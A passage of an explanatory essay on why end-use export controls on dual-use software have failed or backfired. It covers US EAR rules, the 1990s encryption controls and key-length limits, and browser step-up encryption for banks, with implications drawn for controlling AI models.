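# Why end-use controls on dual-use software have failed or backfired, and what that implies for AI

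## How export rules classify software: by item, by customer and by use

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Some cover weapons, and others cover dual-use items, which have civilian uses as well as military or otherwise harmful ones. For example, a program that finds weak points in a computer network is useful to both the network's owner and an attacker. Governments try to stop the few harmful dual-use sales without blocking the rest. This is hard with machinery and harder with software, because a copy costs almost nothing to make and can be sent abroad without passing through customs.

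In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs dual-use controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Much of what it controls comes from lists that about 40 states agree on through the Wassenaar Arrangement and then write into their own laws. Emailing a file abroad counts as an export, and so does releasing controlled source code to a foreign national inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

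Since the early 1990s, governments have applied export controls to encryption, hacking tools and spyware, chip-design software, the computing power behind AI (from October 2022) and AI models (from January 2025). Officials mostly classified the software by what it could do or who was buying it, and several of the best-known rules considered purpose only when deciding exceptions. These rules are often described as attempts to permit good uses of software and forbid bad ones, which is only partly right.

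### Three triggers for a licence

According to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, an American exporter has to establish five facts about a sale: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it and what else the recipient does. The destination affects nearly every part of this assessment, and the item, the customer and the use can each trigger a licence requirement.

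To control exports by item, BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, which describes products by their technical features. The exporter finds the matching entry, looks up the destination on a chart of countries, and needs a licence if the cell has an X, regardless of the buyer or the intended use. This is called list-based control. Products that fall under the EAR but match no entry go into a catch-all class, EAR99, and usually need no licence. BIS also grants licence exceptions, which let sellers export some listed products without applying if they meet stated conditions.

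A control on the customer, or end-user control, restricts exports to named buyers or types of buyer. The best-known example is the Entity List, which names foreign companies and institutions. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended the extension. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027 under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

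An end-use control depends on how an item will be used and applies even to products on no list, so specialists also call it a catch-all. Licence exceptions generally do not exempt an export from it.

All three kinds of rule can apply to a single kind of product. Suppose an American company sells software for penetration testing, in which hired specialists attack a client's network to find its weak points. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) explain which of these tools are on the control list. Port scanners, which check which entrances to a computer are open, are not on it, and neither are vulnerability scanners that find weaknesses without exploiting them. A tool specially designed to launch exploits (code that takes advantage of a weakness) is on the list if those exploits evade monitoring or defeat protections and then extract or alter data. Wassenaar's term for such code is intrusion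 software. BIS lists only the launcher, not the exploit itself. If the launcher uses encryption, as many commercial ones do, it falls under a different, older part of the list.

Take a launcher without encryption. By default it needs a licence, but a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports removes the need for most buyers. The terms are in the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the eCFR being the government's online edition of its regulations. If no other restriction applies to the buyer, they work out like this:

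| Buyer of the launcher | Does the seller need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Company or ministry in Germany | No |
| Commercial bank or civilian hospital in China | No |
| Private software firm in China | Yes, unless the sale is for fixing a vulnerability or responding to an incident |
| Government ministry in China | Yes |
| Anyone in Iran | Yes |
| Any buyer, if the seller has reason to know of a planned break-in | Yes |

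Almost all of the sorting is by customer. Purpose matters narrowly in the third row, where BIS told exporters that a general wish to improve the customer's security does not qualify. It also matters in the last row, as a condition on the exception. A seller could once have tried to avoid that condition by adding encryption to the product and using the encryption exception instead. BIS then added the same restriction to that exception, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *BIS Finalizes Changes to New License Exception* (2022).

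The company needs a licence to send the launcher to the Chinese ministry, but BIS does not count it as an export when a tester runs such software from a server in the United States against a client's network abroad. The rules apply to the transfer of a copy, and much modern software runs on remote servers, so its users never receive a copy.

The port scanner is not on any list, and the company can sell it almost anywhere. But if the seller knows that the buyer wants it for building long-range missiles in a country on BIS's missile-concern list, the sale needs a licence because of that use alone.

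### How the weapons catch-alls work

Under sections 744.2 to 744.4 of the EAR, nobody may export any item subject to the EAR without a licence if they know at the time that it will go into a programme for nuclear weapons, missiles, drones, or chemical or biological weapons.

The details differ by type of weapon. The eCFR's *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* exempt a list of countries and also cover some civilian nuclear plants. The chemical and biological section applies to weapons work anywhere in the world and allows no licence exceptions, according to BIS's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*. For missiles, the main test is a range of at least 300 kilometres in a listed country. The eCFR's *Restrictions on certain rocket systems* also require a licence if the seller knows the item is for a rocket or drone in such a country but cannot find out its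 range.

When a company does apply for a licence, officials have to judge the use that the customer states. In nuclear cases, the first factor on the eCFR's list is whether the product suits the stated use and whether that use suits the buyer. This plausibility check works best on specialised equipment, because a general-purpose program suits almost any stated use.

These sections depend on the meaning of "know". The EAR definition covers certainty and also, in the words BIS quoted in 2004, "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law-school blog, traces the standard in the EAR to 1996 and notes that American foreign-bribery law uses the same idea against companies that pay bribes through agents and deliberately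 avoid asking about them. In 2004 BIS proposed to replace "high probability" and add a "reasonable person" standard, which would have made it easier to hold careless exporters liable. BIS's definitions still had the old wording in August 2026. An exporter who deliberately avoids the facts therefore has knowledge in the legal sense, but one who honestly misses something a more alert colleague would have noticed has a fair defence.

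A seller may take the customer's word without checking it, unless a specific rule requires more or a "red flag" appears. BIS advises exporters to look for these flags, which are circumstances that suggest a false story, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a buyer offering cash for something people normally finance, or a customer wanting a product without knowing what it does. If a flag appears, the seller must inquire, and if the answers do not explain it, the seller must drop the sale or put the facts before BIS. Companies are not allowed to tell sales staff to avoid the subject of end use, and what one employee knows can count as the firm's knowledge.

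BIS wrote this guidance with physical goods in mind. Four of the first twelve red flags concern delivery dates, freight forwarders, shipping routes and packaging, none of which are involved when a customer downloads a program. Authorities also see far less of software transfers than of shipments, according to Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and have to rely on investigations such as audits with digital forensics. Exporters and authorities therefore often have to rely more on the declared purpose for software than for a lathe, and they have less evidence to check it against.

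Sometimes BIS knows more than the exporter and can inform a single company that a specified export needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" of use in a weapons programme or diversion to one. Diversion means passing an item to a use or user other than the declared one. Exporters call the document an is-informed letter. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give or direct such a notice, and an oral notice must be followed by a written one within two working days. Once the letter arrives, the company can no longer dispute what it knew. BIS can act this way against one seller in a matter of days, without publishing a rule. A company that receives no letter still has to obey the general prohibition.

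Section 744.6 applies to people as well as items. A "US person", which includes American companies as well as citizens and residents, may not "support" the weapons programmes above, or military intelligence in a short list of countries including China and Russia. The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* defines support broadly, to include any contract, service or job that the person knows may assist a forbidden end use, even if no American product is involved. BIS relied on the military-intelligence category in its June 2026 order about two AI models from Anthropic.

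But the control applies only when the person knows their support serves a listed end use, and ordinary military or police work is not listed. In 2022 Congress gave BIS power to cover support for foreign military, security and intelligence services generally. BIS proposed rules to do this in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), but two years later it had not added them to section 744.6.

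### Why published software falls outside

None of the controls on items cover published software. Under section 734.7 of the EAR (eCFR, *Published*), unclassified software is "published" once its owner has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example by posting it on an open website. It is then not subject to the EAR, so the control list, the Entity List and the weapons catch-alls do not apply to it. A free, openly posted exploit launcher is therefore outside the rules that govern an equivalent commercial product. Most open-source software is also outside them, as the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, explains to its developers.

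Published software is exempt partly for constitutional reasons, which American courts considered in cases over encryption code in the 1990s. The exemption also has a practical basis. According to an account on the legal news site Mondaq, BIS reasoned in 2011 that removing published encryption software from the rules would change nothing, because anyone could already download it. That makes sense for software that is already public, but the exemption also gives developers an incentive to publish, since a developer who would need a licence to sell a tool to ten customers needs none to give it to everybody.

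Published encryption software still falls under the EAR unless its source code meets certain conditions. Files posted online also fall under the EAR if a 3D printer or machine tool can turn them directly into a gun or its frame. The weapons part of the US-person rule still applies after software is published, since it governs what Americans do regardless of where their tools came from. An American who used an openly published AI model to help someone build a biological weapon would break section 744.6, but a foreigner abroad who did the same would not.

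### The argument for controlling use

Analysts at CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, wrote the best short defence of end-use controls soon after GPT-4 appeared, while Washington was discussing new laws for AI. They argued that people had overlooked a tool more than thirty years old. The government created the catch-all controls in the early 1990s for widely available products that were still useful in weapons work, and an AI model fits that description well. Nobody has to put the model on a list first. If BIS feared that a foreign company was about to pass an American model to a missile developer, it could tell the company that it now needed a licence, and then refuse one.

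The CSET analysts also thought such controls would help officials who cannot write "clear and enforceable technical thresholds" for dangerous AI. A list has to specify a number or a feature, and the number goes out of date as the technology improves, which is not a problem for a rule about helping to build a bioweapon. Controls on what US persons do can also reach work with open-source models, and the analysts see no free-speech problem because the government would be restricting conduct, not publication.

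They acknowledged that the controls miss anyone who has no knowledge of a weapons use and has heard nothing from BIS, foreigners abroad working with products outside American jurisdiction, and activity wholly inside the United States that involves no foreigners. The first gap is by far the largest for general-purpose software, because sellers seldom know what any one customer is doing. Widening the rules would cause other problems. Brockmann argues that no government could control every transfer of broadly useful models and training data without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. Some end-use controls also rely on thresholds. BIS's newest, on chips for data centres serving Chinese companies, depends on both the exporter's knowledge and a computing-power threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

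### What counts as failure

Much of the history of software controls is only indirect evidence about end-use controls, because it concerns a different kind of rule. In the 1990s the US government sorted encryption by its strength and by the customer, with exceptions for purposes such as banking. The intrusion-software rule that the Wassenaar states agreed in 2013 described a technology in order to catch its use for spying and break-ins. The American version that BIS (2015) proposed would have required a licence to export systems designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software to any destination except Canada. That description covered defenders' copies as well as attackers'. Neither rule was a pure end-use control. If the 2013 rule went wrong, that is evidence about describing technology and only indirectly about judging purpose. If a licensed bank turned out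 to be a front, that would be evidence about trusting a declared customer.

The first question about each rule is whether it kept the software from its target. The target may still get such software through a licensed buyer, from a seller in another country, from a public website or by writing its own. The right comparison is with what the target would have had without the rule, so a delay of some years is a partial success.

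Export rules also harm legitimate users, who have lost sales, waited months for licences, settled for weaker products and held back research they were afraid to share. That harm can be too great to justify a rule, even one that keeps its target out.

Saying that a rule backfired is a stronger claim than either. A rule backfires when it causes the harm it was meant to prevent, as when a measure meant to protect networks makes them easier to break into. It is not enough that the harm happened while the rule was in force.

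The evidence on these points is lopsided. Companies complain publicly about lost sales and researchers write about projects they gave up, but intelligence services don't disclose that they failed to buy a tool, and the officials who stopped the sale usually cannot discuss it. Public records will therefore tend to make controls look worse on the first test than they were, by an amount nobody outside government can measure.

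## Encryption controls by key length and customer, 1992–2000

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies, and the US government licensed its export as it licensed weapons. By the early 1990s banks and software companies needed it too. From 1992 to 2000 officials tried several ways to let ordinary businesses use it while keeping it from foreigners whose messages American agencies wanted to read.

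### Why a cipher counted as a weapon

The State Department's Munitions List, which was separate from the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, included almost any product that could keep a message secret. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2005), who both worked at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, trace this to the period after the Second World War, when governments bought nearly all serious cryptographic equipment. The few civilian products, such as simple voice scramblers, had little in common with a military cipher machine, so the munitions label did little harm.

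Classifying encryption as a munition did harm later because munitions rules are poorly suited to ordinary commerce. An exporter needed approval for each product and each customer. That could take weeks or months, and a manufacturer who sold through resellers often did not know who the final customer was. For dual-use goods, the Commerce Department had to decide within 120 days and consider whether buyers could get an equivalent abroad, and a court could review its decisions. None of this applied to the State Department, which licensed munitions exports, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress requested.

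A product's end use did not affect whether it belonged on the Munitions List, but each licence specified the permitted end uses, and the exporter had to write them into the sales contract. If the buyer violated these limits, the United States could prosecute the buyer, refuse it further exports or ask its government for help, and the exporter could sue. The Council described these remedies as cumbersome, uncertain and slow, though officials did use them.

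By the late 1970s encryption was no longer confined to the military. The government had adopted a public cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977, and academics were publishing new methods. Officials now had to tell civilian encryption from military encryption. They could recognise a device that identifies aircraft to military radar, or hardware built to meet military limits on radiation leaking from it. But a cipher on an office computer works the same way whoever uses it. Diffie and Landau compare the problem with guns, which officials can sort by calibre because people don't hunt with artillery, whereas a cipher good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message.

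Officials sorted encryption by strength anyway.

### The 40-bit deal of 1992

In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, reached an agreement with the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software. Mass-market programs could get quick export approval if they used one of two RSA ciphers, RC2 or RC4, with keys no longer than 40 bits. These products moved from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's, and the government reviewed each one only once, regardless of who bought it.

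Key length was the best-known condition, but the software also had to prevent users from altering the cipher or swapping in another. The company had to encrypt test data from the State Department and send back the correct result. Officials set out these terms in a departmental newsletter rather than in formal regulations, so they could change them without asking for public comment.

The Council's committee found no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits, and its best guess was that the number was a political compromise. Diffie and Landau doubt that either side liked the result. In 1992 a personal computer could break a 40-bit message in about a month by trying every key, and a business plan or a personnel file has to stay secret for longer than that. The NSA's concern was volume. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. If even a few percent of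 the world's traffic had been weakly encrypted, that sorting would have become much harder, even if the agency could easily break any single message.

### The arithmetic of 40, 56 and 128 bits

An *n*-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. DES uses a 56-bit key, which has about 72 quadrillion, or 65,536 times as many, and a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that could try every 40-bit key in one second would need about 18 hours to try every 56-bit key and about 10 billion billion years to try every 128-bit key.

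At the end of 1995, seven cryptographers estimated how long attackers would need to find a key, and at what cost, using either ready-made programmable chips or custom chips (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996, *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*). A single $400 programmable card could find a 40-bit key in five hours on average, at a cost of about eight cents per key. The table shows what larger budgets could buy, with a modern graphics card for comparison. The times are averages, which assume that the attacker finds the key halfway through the search. The 128-bit row for 1995 multiplies the group's 56-bit figures by 2⁷².

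| Key length | $10,000 of programmable chips, 1995 | $300 million of custom chips, 1995 | One consumer graphics card, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 12 minutes | 0.0002 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 56 bits | 556 days | 12 seconds | 2.3 days |
| 128 bits | 7 × 10²¹ years | 2 × 10¹⁵ years | 3 × 10¹⁹ years |

The last column assumes a speed of about 184 billion DES keys a second, from a thread that afd (2025), in *[Benchmark] GeForce RTX 5090* opened on the forum of the password-cracking program hashcat. Another user there measured higher speeds after updating the software, so the times are probably too long. RC4 takes more work per key than DES. Blaze and colleagues thought such differences were equivalent to at most eight bits of key length, which would lengthen the three seconds to about 13 minutes.

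The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members wanted to export stronger products, paid for the one-day meeting behind the 1996 estimates. Practical tests still supported the estimates' main point. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, broke a 40-bit message in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. The following January a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days on one $83,000 graphics computer.

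DES lasted a little longer. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposed the controls, recovered a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000, according to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*. The machine found the key after trying a quarter of the possible keys. The average would have been about four and a half days, which falls between the 3 hours that Blaze and colleagues had estimated for $300,000 of custom chips and the 19 days they had estimated for programmable ones. The foundation's machine tried 92 billion keys a second, half the speed of the 2025 graphics card. *Closing the Door on Net-NTLMv1* (Losby, 2026) showed that hardware costing under $600 could recover some 56-bit keys with the help of precomputed tables.

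Encrypting data with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than with a 40-bit key, so the shorter key did not save money and customers had no technical reason to accept it.

### Exceptions for logins, banks and subsidiaries

Besides key length, the government's controls depended on what a product did and who the customer was. The government transferred control of software that only proved a user's identity or detected tampering, without hiding any content, to the Commerce Department, case by case from 1987 and as a category in 1990.

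The export rules' distinction between authentication and confidentiality was hard to apply to software, because the same cipher often does both. Kerberos, a widely used system for checking who is logging in to a network, could also encrypt traffic as a secondary feature. Most sites that distributed it removed all the cryptographic code, including the code for logins, to avoid trouble with the export rules. One company told the Council's committee that it had removed every cryptographic feature from a product, even the exempt ones.

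Banks received the most generous treatment. Products made specifically for banking or money transactions could use encryption of any strength, because officials accepted that the world's financial system needed strong protection and banks were then the main customers for encryption anyway. Informally, banks could usually get licences for strong encryption of their other internal messages as well. This treatment of banks was the closest the government came to sorting encryption by purpose. It was workable because banks are easy to identify and a vendor could build a product that encrypted payments and little else. One company won permission for strong encryption in software for Internet commerce on condition that the encryption covered only a small part of each message.

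Electronic commerce was already wearing the category away. Once shops, manufacturers and their customers were all sending payment details over the Internet, a "money transaction" could be almost anyone's message. (Browser makers later tried to reserve strong encryption for banks' websites, with lasting consequences for security.)

The government also usually approved strong encryption for foreign offices and subsidiaries of American firms, though it never wrote this into the regulations. Vendors often could not tell in advance whether a customer counted as American-controlled. One multinational ran a customer-support office in China on premises that a Chinese company owned. Because the site was not American-controlled, the export rules made it hard for the multinational to encrypt its computer files there, and burglars copied them along with its papers. American-controlled offices also faced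 delays. One company waited more than a year for a licence to use its own software with its foreign offices, after officials had called the approval a formality. The State Department held up an American bank's encryption for its branch in China because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract.

### Clipper and key recovery

In early 1993 the government proposed instead to replace DES with an 80-bit cipher, which would be about 17 million times harder to break by trying every key. Federal agencies would hold the keys in split form, an arrangement known as key escrow, so that officials could decrypt messages when they needed to. The public knew the scheme as Clipper, the name of its chip. If it had worked, officials would no longer have needed to judge a buyer's purpose, because they could have read the traffic of any buyer who turned out to be hostile.

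The government adopted Clipper as a federal standard in 1994, but few customers wanted it. Matt Blaze, then at AT&T, demonstrated weaknesses in the escrow system. Foreign buyers, whose messages the NSA most wanted to read, also had an obvious reason to avoid a product whose keys the US government held.

Key escrow survived as an export condition. In August 1995 officials offered to allow exports of software with keys of up to 64 bits if its makers "properly escrowed" the keys. In 1996 the Council's committee opposed aggressive promotion of escrow but supported pilot projects, Tech Monitor reported. It also recommended letting companies export DES products easily. The administration instead let companies export 56-bit products in 1997 and 1998 if they submitted a plan for developing and selling encryption with "recovery" features, as the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* describes.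 Products that already had such features could be exported at any key length after a single review. Late in 1996 the administration also moved control of most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, now BIS.

The staff moved from State to Commerce along with the job, so many people expected little real change. But the Justice Department had joined the process, and the public case for controls shifted toward terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. Diffie and Landau argue that this weakened support for the policy within the government. Key recovery under a court order suited the police but was much less useful for the NSA's secret bulk interception, so the intelligence agencies lost enthusiasm for the proposals.

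In September 1998, before the two years were up, the government dropped the condition and freed most exports of encryption with keys of up to 56 bits. Two months earlier, a non-profit group had broken a 56-bit key in 56 hours, and by September customers expected 128 bits.

### The rule of January 2000

The administration spent 1998 trying to get other countries to adopt similar controls. In December the Wassenaar states agreed to lift controls on mass-market encryption with keys of up to 64 bits, which implied controls on longer keys. In 1999 a report for the European Parliament drew attention to Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted commercial satellite traffic. Many Europeans suspected economic espionage, and their governments became much less willing to help keep encryption weak. In Congress, five House committees passed a bill to relax the controls and the Senate Commerce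 Committee approved another, but neither went further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Programmers were also challenging the rules in court as limits on free speech.

The administration announced on 16 September 1999 that it would loosen the controls, and the new rule took effect on 14 January 2000. Key length was no longer a major test. The rule created a category of "retail" products, which were sold widely or given away and not customised for each buyer. Companies could export these after a single government review, and could ship if they heard nothing within 30 days. Products for protecting large communications networks could not count as retail. For non-retail products, the customer mattered most, and many could go to businesses but not to governments without a licence. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy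 Report* (2001), the government kept some licence requirements so that officials could review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and "nations of concern".

Sorting by customer made more sense than sorting by key length. The NSA's main targets were national communication systems, and the rule placed the strictest controls on the equipment that protects them. But exporters still had to decide which customers counted as governments, and the status of partly state-owned telephone companies continued to cause friction. In June 2000 the European Union abolished licences for sales among its members and to close partners, and the United States matched it in July.

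### Did the controls keep encryption scarce abroad?

Thirteen of the sixteen members of the Council's committee had security clearances. The committee heard from officials and companies and read product literature, but did not systematically survey exporters. It concluded that the controls had helped delay the spread of strong encryption because American firms made over half the world's sales of information technology, the controls clearly limited what those firms could sell, and few foreign companies offered encryption built into ordinary software.

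Critics replied by counting foreign products. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, began a survey in 1993 and by March 1996 had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones. The committee was not much impressed, because the company had brochures for the products but copies of fewer than one in ten. When the committee read some of the foreign brochures, it found serious flaws. One British product accepted a key of a single character, and an Israeli one had a "super-password" that the vendor supplied. The committee had no reason to think that comparable American security products were better. A magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography had opened files protected by four out of eight popular American programs in under two hours.

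*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), the last big count before the reform, reported 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers stronger than DES. The researchers found the products by posting requests to mailing lists, reading trade publications and searching the web. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, partly funded the survey, and two of the five authors worked for a security vendor. George Washington University, where the other three worked, says the survey arguably helped change the rules.

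The count is believable, but it shows only that a determined buyer could find strong encryption outside the United States, not how many people used it. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. A specialist product that users must find, install and learn protects far fewer messages than encryption built into a word processor or browser. Schneier (1999) complained in *International Cryptography* that, as the evidence came in, officials moved from denying that foreign products existed to saying that they were no good. Both sides were partly right, since foreign encryption was available but mostly in a form that few people would bother to use.

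That gap gave foreign companies an opening. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. By 1998 it had half the European market for Internet banking software, though encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. Some foreign vendors also warned customers on their websites that American products meant red tape and weak ciphers.

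### What the controls cost exporters

Industry groups gave large estimates of lost business. The Business Software Alliance told Congress in 1993 that $6–9 billion of American revenue was "at risk". In 1995 the Computer Systems Policy Project, an association of computer companies, forecast that by 2000 $3–6 billion a year would be at risk on encryption products and another $30–60 billion on the systems sold with them. The Software Publishers Association cited a much smaller figure, $160 million in known losses in 1993.

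The larger figures count revenue that might have depended on encryption, often including the whole price of a computer system, rather than lost sales. The committee could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It would defend only a minimum of a few hundred million dollars a year, which was also a measure of the market rather than of lost sales.

Individual lost sales were hard to identify because a foreign customer might never invite an American bid, or might choose a rival for several reasons and explain none of them. Official statistics were also of limited use. National security officials said they approved nearly all applications, but vendors said they did not apply when early conversations went badly. Some companies gave the committee evidence only in confidence because they feared that public criticism would hurt their next application. So the public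 figures probably exaggerated the total, while some real complaints never became public.

### One weak version for everyone

The most serious charge against the controls is that they weakened the encryption sold to Americans. No law stopped an American company from selling strong encryption inside the United States, and the government never seriously tried to get one. Diffie and Landau argue that export rules limited domestic encryption anyway. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed a product it could export. Adding strong encryption later for American customers was a poor option because security works best when engineers build it in from the start. A second version also added marketing and support costs, had to work with the foreign version, and reminded foreign customers that they were getting less. Most firms therefore shipped only the weak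 version.

The Council's committee found examples of export controls leaving Americans with weaker encryption. Netscape sold a boxed browser in the United States with 128-bit encryption, but far more Americans used the free download, which had only the weaker encryption allowed for export because people abroad could also get it. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that American customers could replace, though the committee expected that many would not. The FBI told the committee that export controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption in the United States.

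The main objection to this account is that demand was low. Diffie and Landau concede that firms would have paid for a second version if enough Americans had wanted one, and in the mid-1990s most customers did not ask for one. But low demand is also why the default mattered so much. People who never thought about encryption got whatever the product included, and the export rules influenced what was included.

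Diffie and Landau go further and say that the government came to use export controls at least as much for their effect at home as abroad. The evidence for that intent is weaker than the evidence for the domestic effect. The Council did list "monitoring and influencing" commercial cryptography among the purposes of the controls, but the government could want to influence exported products without planning to weaken domestic ones. Officials also told the committee that they wanted American companies to have good security. Whatever the intent of the controls, they backfired on that aim, because American businesses and their foreign partners sent sensitive information under weaker protection than they could have had.

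### The case for a successful delay

Defenders of the controls can accept nearly all of this and still argue that the delay was worthwhile. Senior intelligence officials told the Council's committee that they expected to lose access to foreign communications eventually, as more people encrypted them, but wanted to postpone the loss. On this view, the long list of foreign products and the final retreat are weak evidence that the controls failed, because each year in which most of the world's traffic stayed readable was a benefit. Even Diffie and Landau say that the policy of preventing widespread encryption succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

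Their forty years, however, mostly came before 1992. For decades hardly anyone outside government wanted encryption, so holding it back was easy. Computer networks created the demand from about 1990, and Diffie and Landau think this turned the policy into a Cold War relic. The case that the controls succeeded in the 1990s rests mainly on the Council's judgement, which the Council itself qualified by noting that few Americans used encryption either, although they could legally buy strong products. Some of the delay abroad was therefore due to indifference, and nobody could say how much.

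The controls also delayed encryption for some users more than others. Major powers designed their own ciphers, some of them unbreakable in practice, which American export rules could not restrict. Large foreign companies could do the same if they cared enough. The committee noted that the most hostile states were also the least likely to hesitate to pirate American software. The controls mostly affected small companies, poorer governments and ordinary users, who would have had encryption if it had come with their software. Keeping those people's messages readable was very useful to an agency that collects in bulk, but it helped much less against a careful enemy.

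The controls probably gave the agencies some extra years of access, at least to targets who relied on ordinary commercial software. What the agencies learned in those years is secret, but the harm is easier to see. Products sold at home were weaker, and the exportable ciphers stayed in software long after the rules had gone. Researchers were still finding ways to exploit them in 2015 and 2016. The National Research Council committee that reviewed encryption policy in 1996 came as close as anyone outside the agencies to weighing the benefits against the harm, since most of its members could see classified material. It concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and recommended that the government relax the controls step by step without abolishing them.

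## Strong encryption for banks only, and the attacks of 2015 and 2016

A foreign bank could get a licence for strong encryption, but its customers used American browsers, whose exported versions encrypted with only 40-bit keys. On 24 June 1997 Netscape and Microsoft, the two leading browser makers, both announced that the Commerce Department would let them export browsers with 128-bit encryption. The browsers could use it only with approved websites, which outside the United States meant banks.

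At the time, officials usually demanded key escrow or recovery in return for strong encryption, but they did not demand it for banks. Microsoft (1997) explained that the law required banks to keep transaction records, and that banks had a history of producing them when the police made a lawful request. So officials gave up little by trusting banks, because they could get the same information from those records.

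### How a browser recognised a bank

Netscape called its system step-up, and Microsoft called its own Server Gated Cryptography. Both extended Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, whose later versions go by the name Transport Layer Security (TLS). An SSL connection opens with a handshake, in which the two computers agree on a cipher and a key. Weinstein, Weinstein and Elgamal, in the Netscape patent *SSL step-up*, describe a procedure with two handshakes:

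1. The browser contacts the site and lists the ciphers it can use. An exported browser lists only weak ones.
2. The site chooses a cipher and sends its certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity. The two computers finish the handshake at export strength.
3. The browser looks in the certificate for a special marker and checks that the certificate traces back to an authority on a list inside the browser.
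4. If the certificate passes, the browser starts a second handshake over the same connection and now offers strong ciphers. If it fails, the session continues at export strength.

The browser needed two handshakes because it had to send its list of ciphers before it saw the certificate, and Netscape did not want to change a protocol already in wide use. The weak first handshake did no harm, since customer data moved only after the second. Users could not edit the list of authorities, which was to include only those the government had approved.

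VeriSign, a certificate company, got its licence in July 1997 after the NSA and the FBI reviewed the plan, according to *VeriSign Gets Commerce Dept OK For Issuance Of 128-Bit IDs*, a news report circulated by Farber (1997). It could issue the special certificates to financial institutions anywhere and to American companies whose servers were in the United States. Certificate authorities had to sign contracts to issue them only to authorised users, as the security blog Unmitigated Risk explains, so a private company decided who counted as a bank. Officials justified the control by purpose, but in practice it was an end-user control, because the certificate showed who owned a site and the browser could not check what the traffic was for.

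The definition of an acceptable customer soon widened. American Banker's *Verisign gets go-ahead on ID certificate sales* reports that in 1999 VeriSign received permission to sell the certificates to online merchants, health-care and insurance organisations, and the overseas subsidiaries of American companies. For merchants, the rule did mention purpose. According to InternetNews' *VeriSign Offers 128-bit Encryption To Hong Kong Web Broker*, the software had to be limited to client-server programs, such as those using SSL, or to programs specially designed for online transactions, which covered most of the commercial web.

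### Unlocking the exported browser

The exported browser already contained the strong ciphers, so anyone who could alter the program could turn them on. By October 1997 an Australian programmer, Farrell McKay, was giving away a patch that enabled them. McKay (1997), in *Fortify for Netscape*, promised 128-bit encryption with any full-strength site, whether or not it had a special certificate.

Ian Goldberg, a researcher at Berkeley, described the method in RISKS Digest (1998), an online forum about computer failures. Netscape's program held a table of ciphers, each flagged as either always available or available only with approved sites. As far as Goldberg could tell, Fortify disabled the check that protected the table and set every flag for web connections to "always available". Fortify included no encryption code, and McKay distributed it from outside the United States.

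Netscape also had a commercial reason to ship one program everywhere. In April 1997 one of its engineers told a mailing list that the company would soon sell the same browser in every country and use a signed policy file to set which ciphers worked where. In France, the file would turn off all encryption. Laurie (1997) replied in *Re: Netscape cripples French software*, asking in surprise whether the export laws allowed this.

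An executive at a large auditing firm told Vin McLellan, another contributor to the digest, that Fortify was "all over Africa", especially in banking. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that some of the banks the exception was meant to serve found it easier to get a free patch than a certificate. Customers could also use add-on programs that ran a weakly encrypted connection inside a strongly encrypted one. In *Fortification* (McCullagh, 1998), a Netscape programmer said the worst result would be losing the company's export licence.

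The limit still had some effect, because most people never patched their browsers and their traffic with ordinary foreign sites stayed at export strength. But anybody with a reason to hide could remove the limit in a few minutes.

### Why weak ciphers outlived the law

When the government dropped most of the limits in January 2000, browser makers moved quickly. Netscape soon offered strong encryption worldwide in 23 languages. Servers changed much more slowly.

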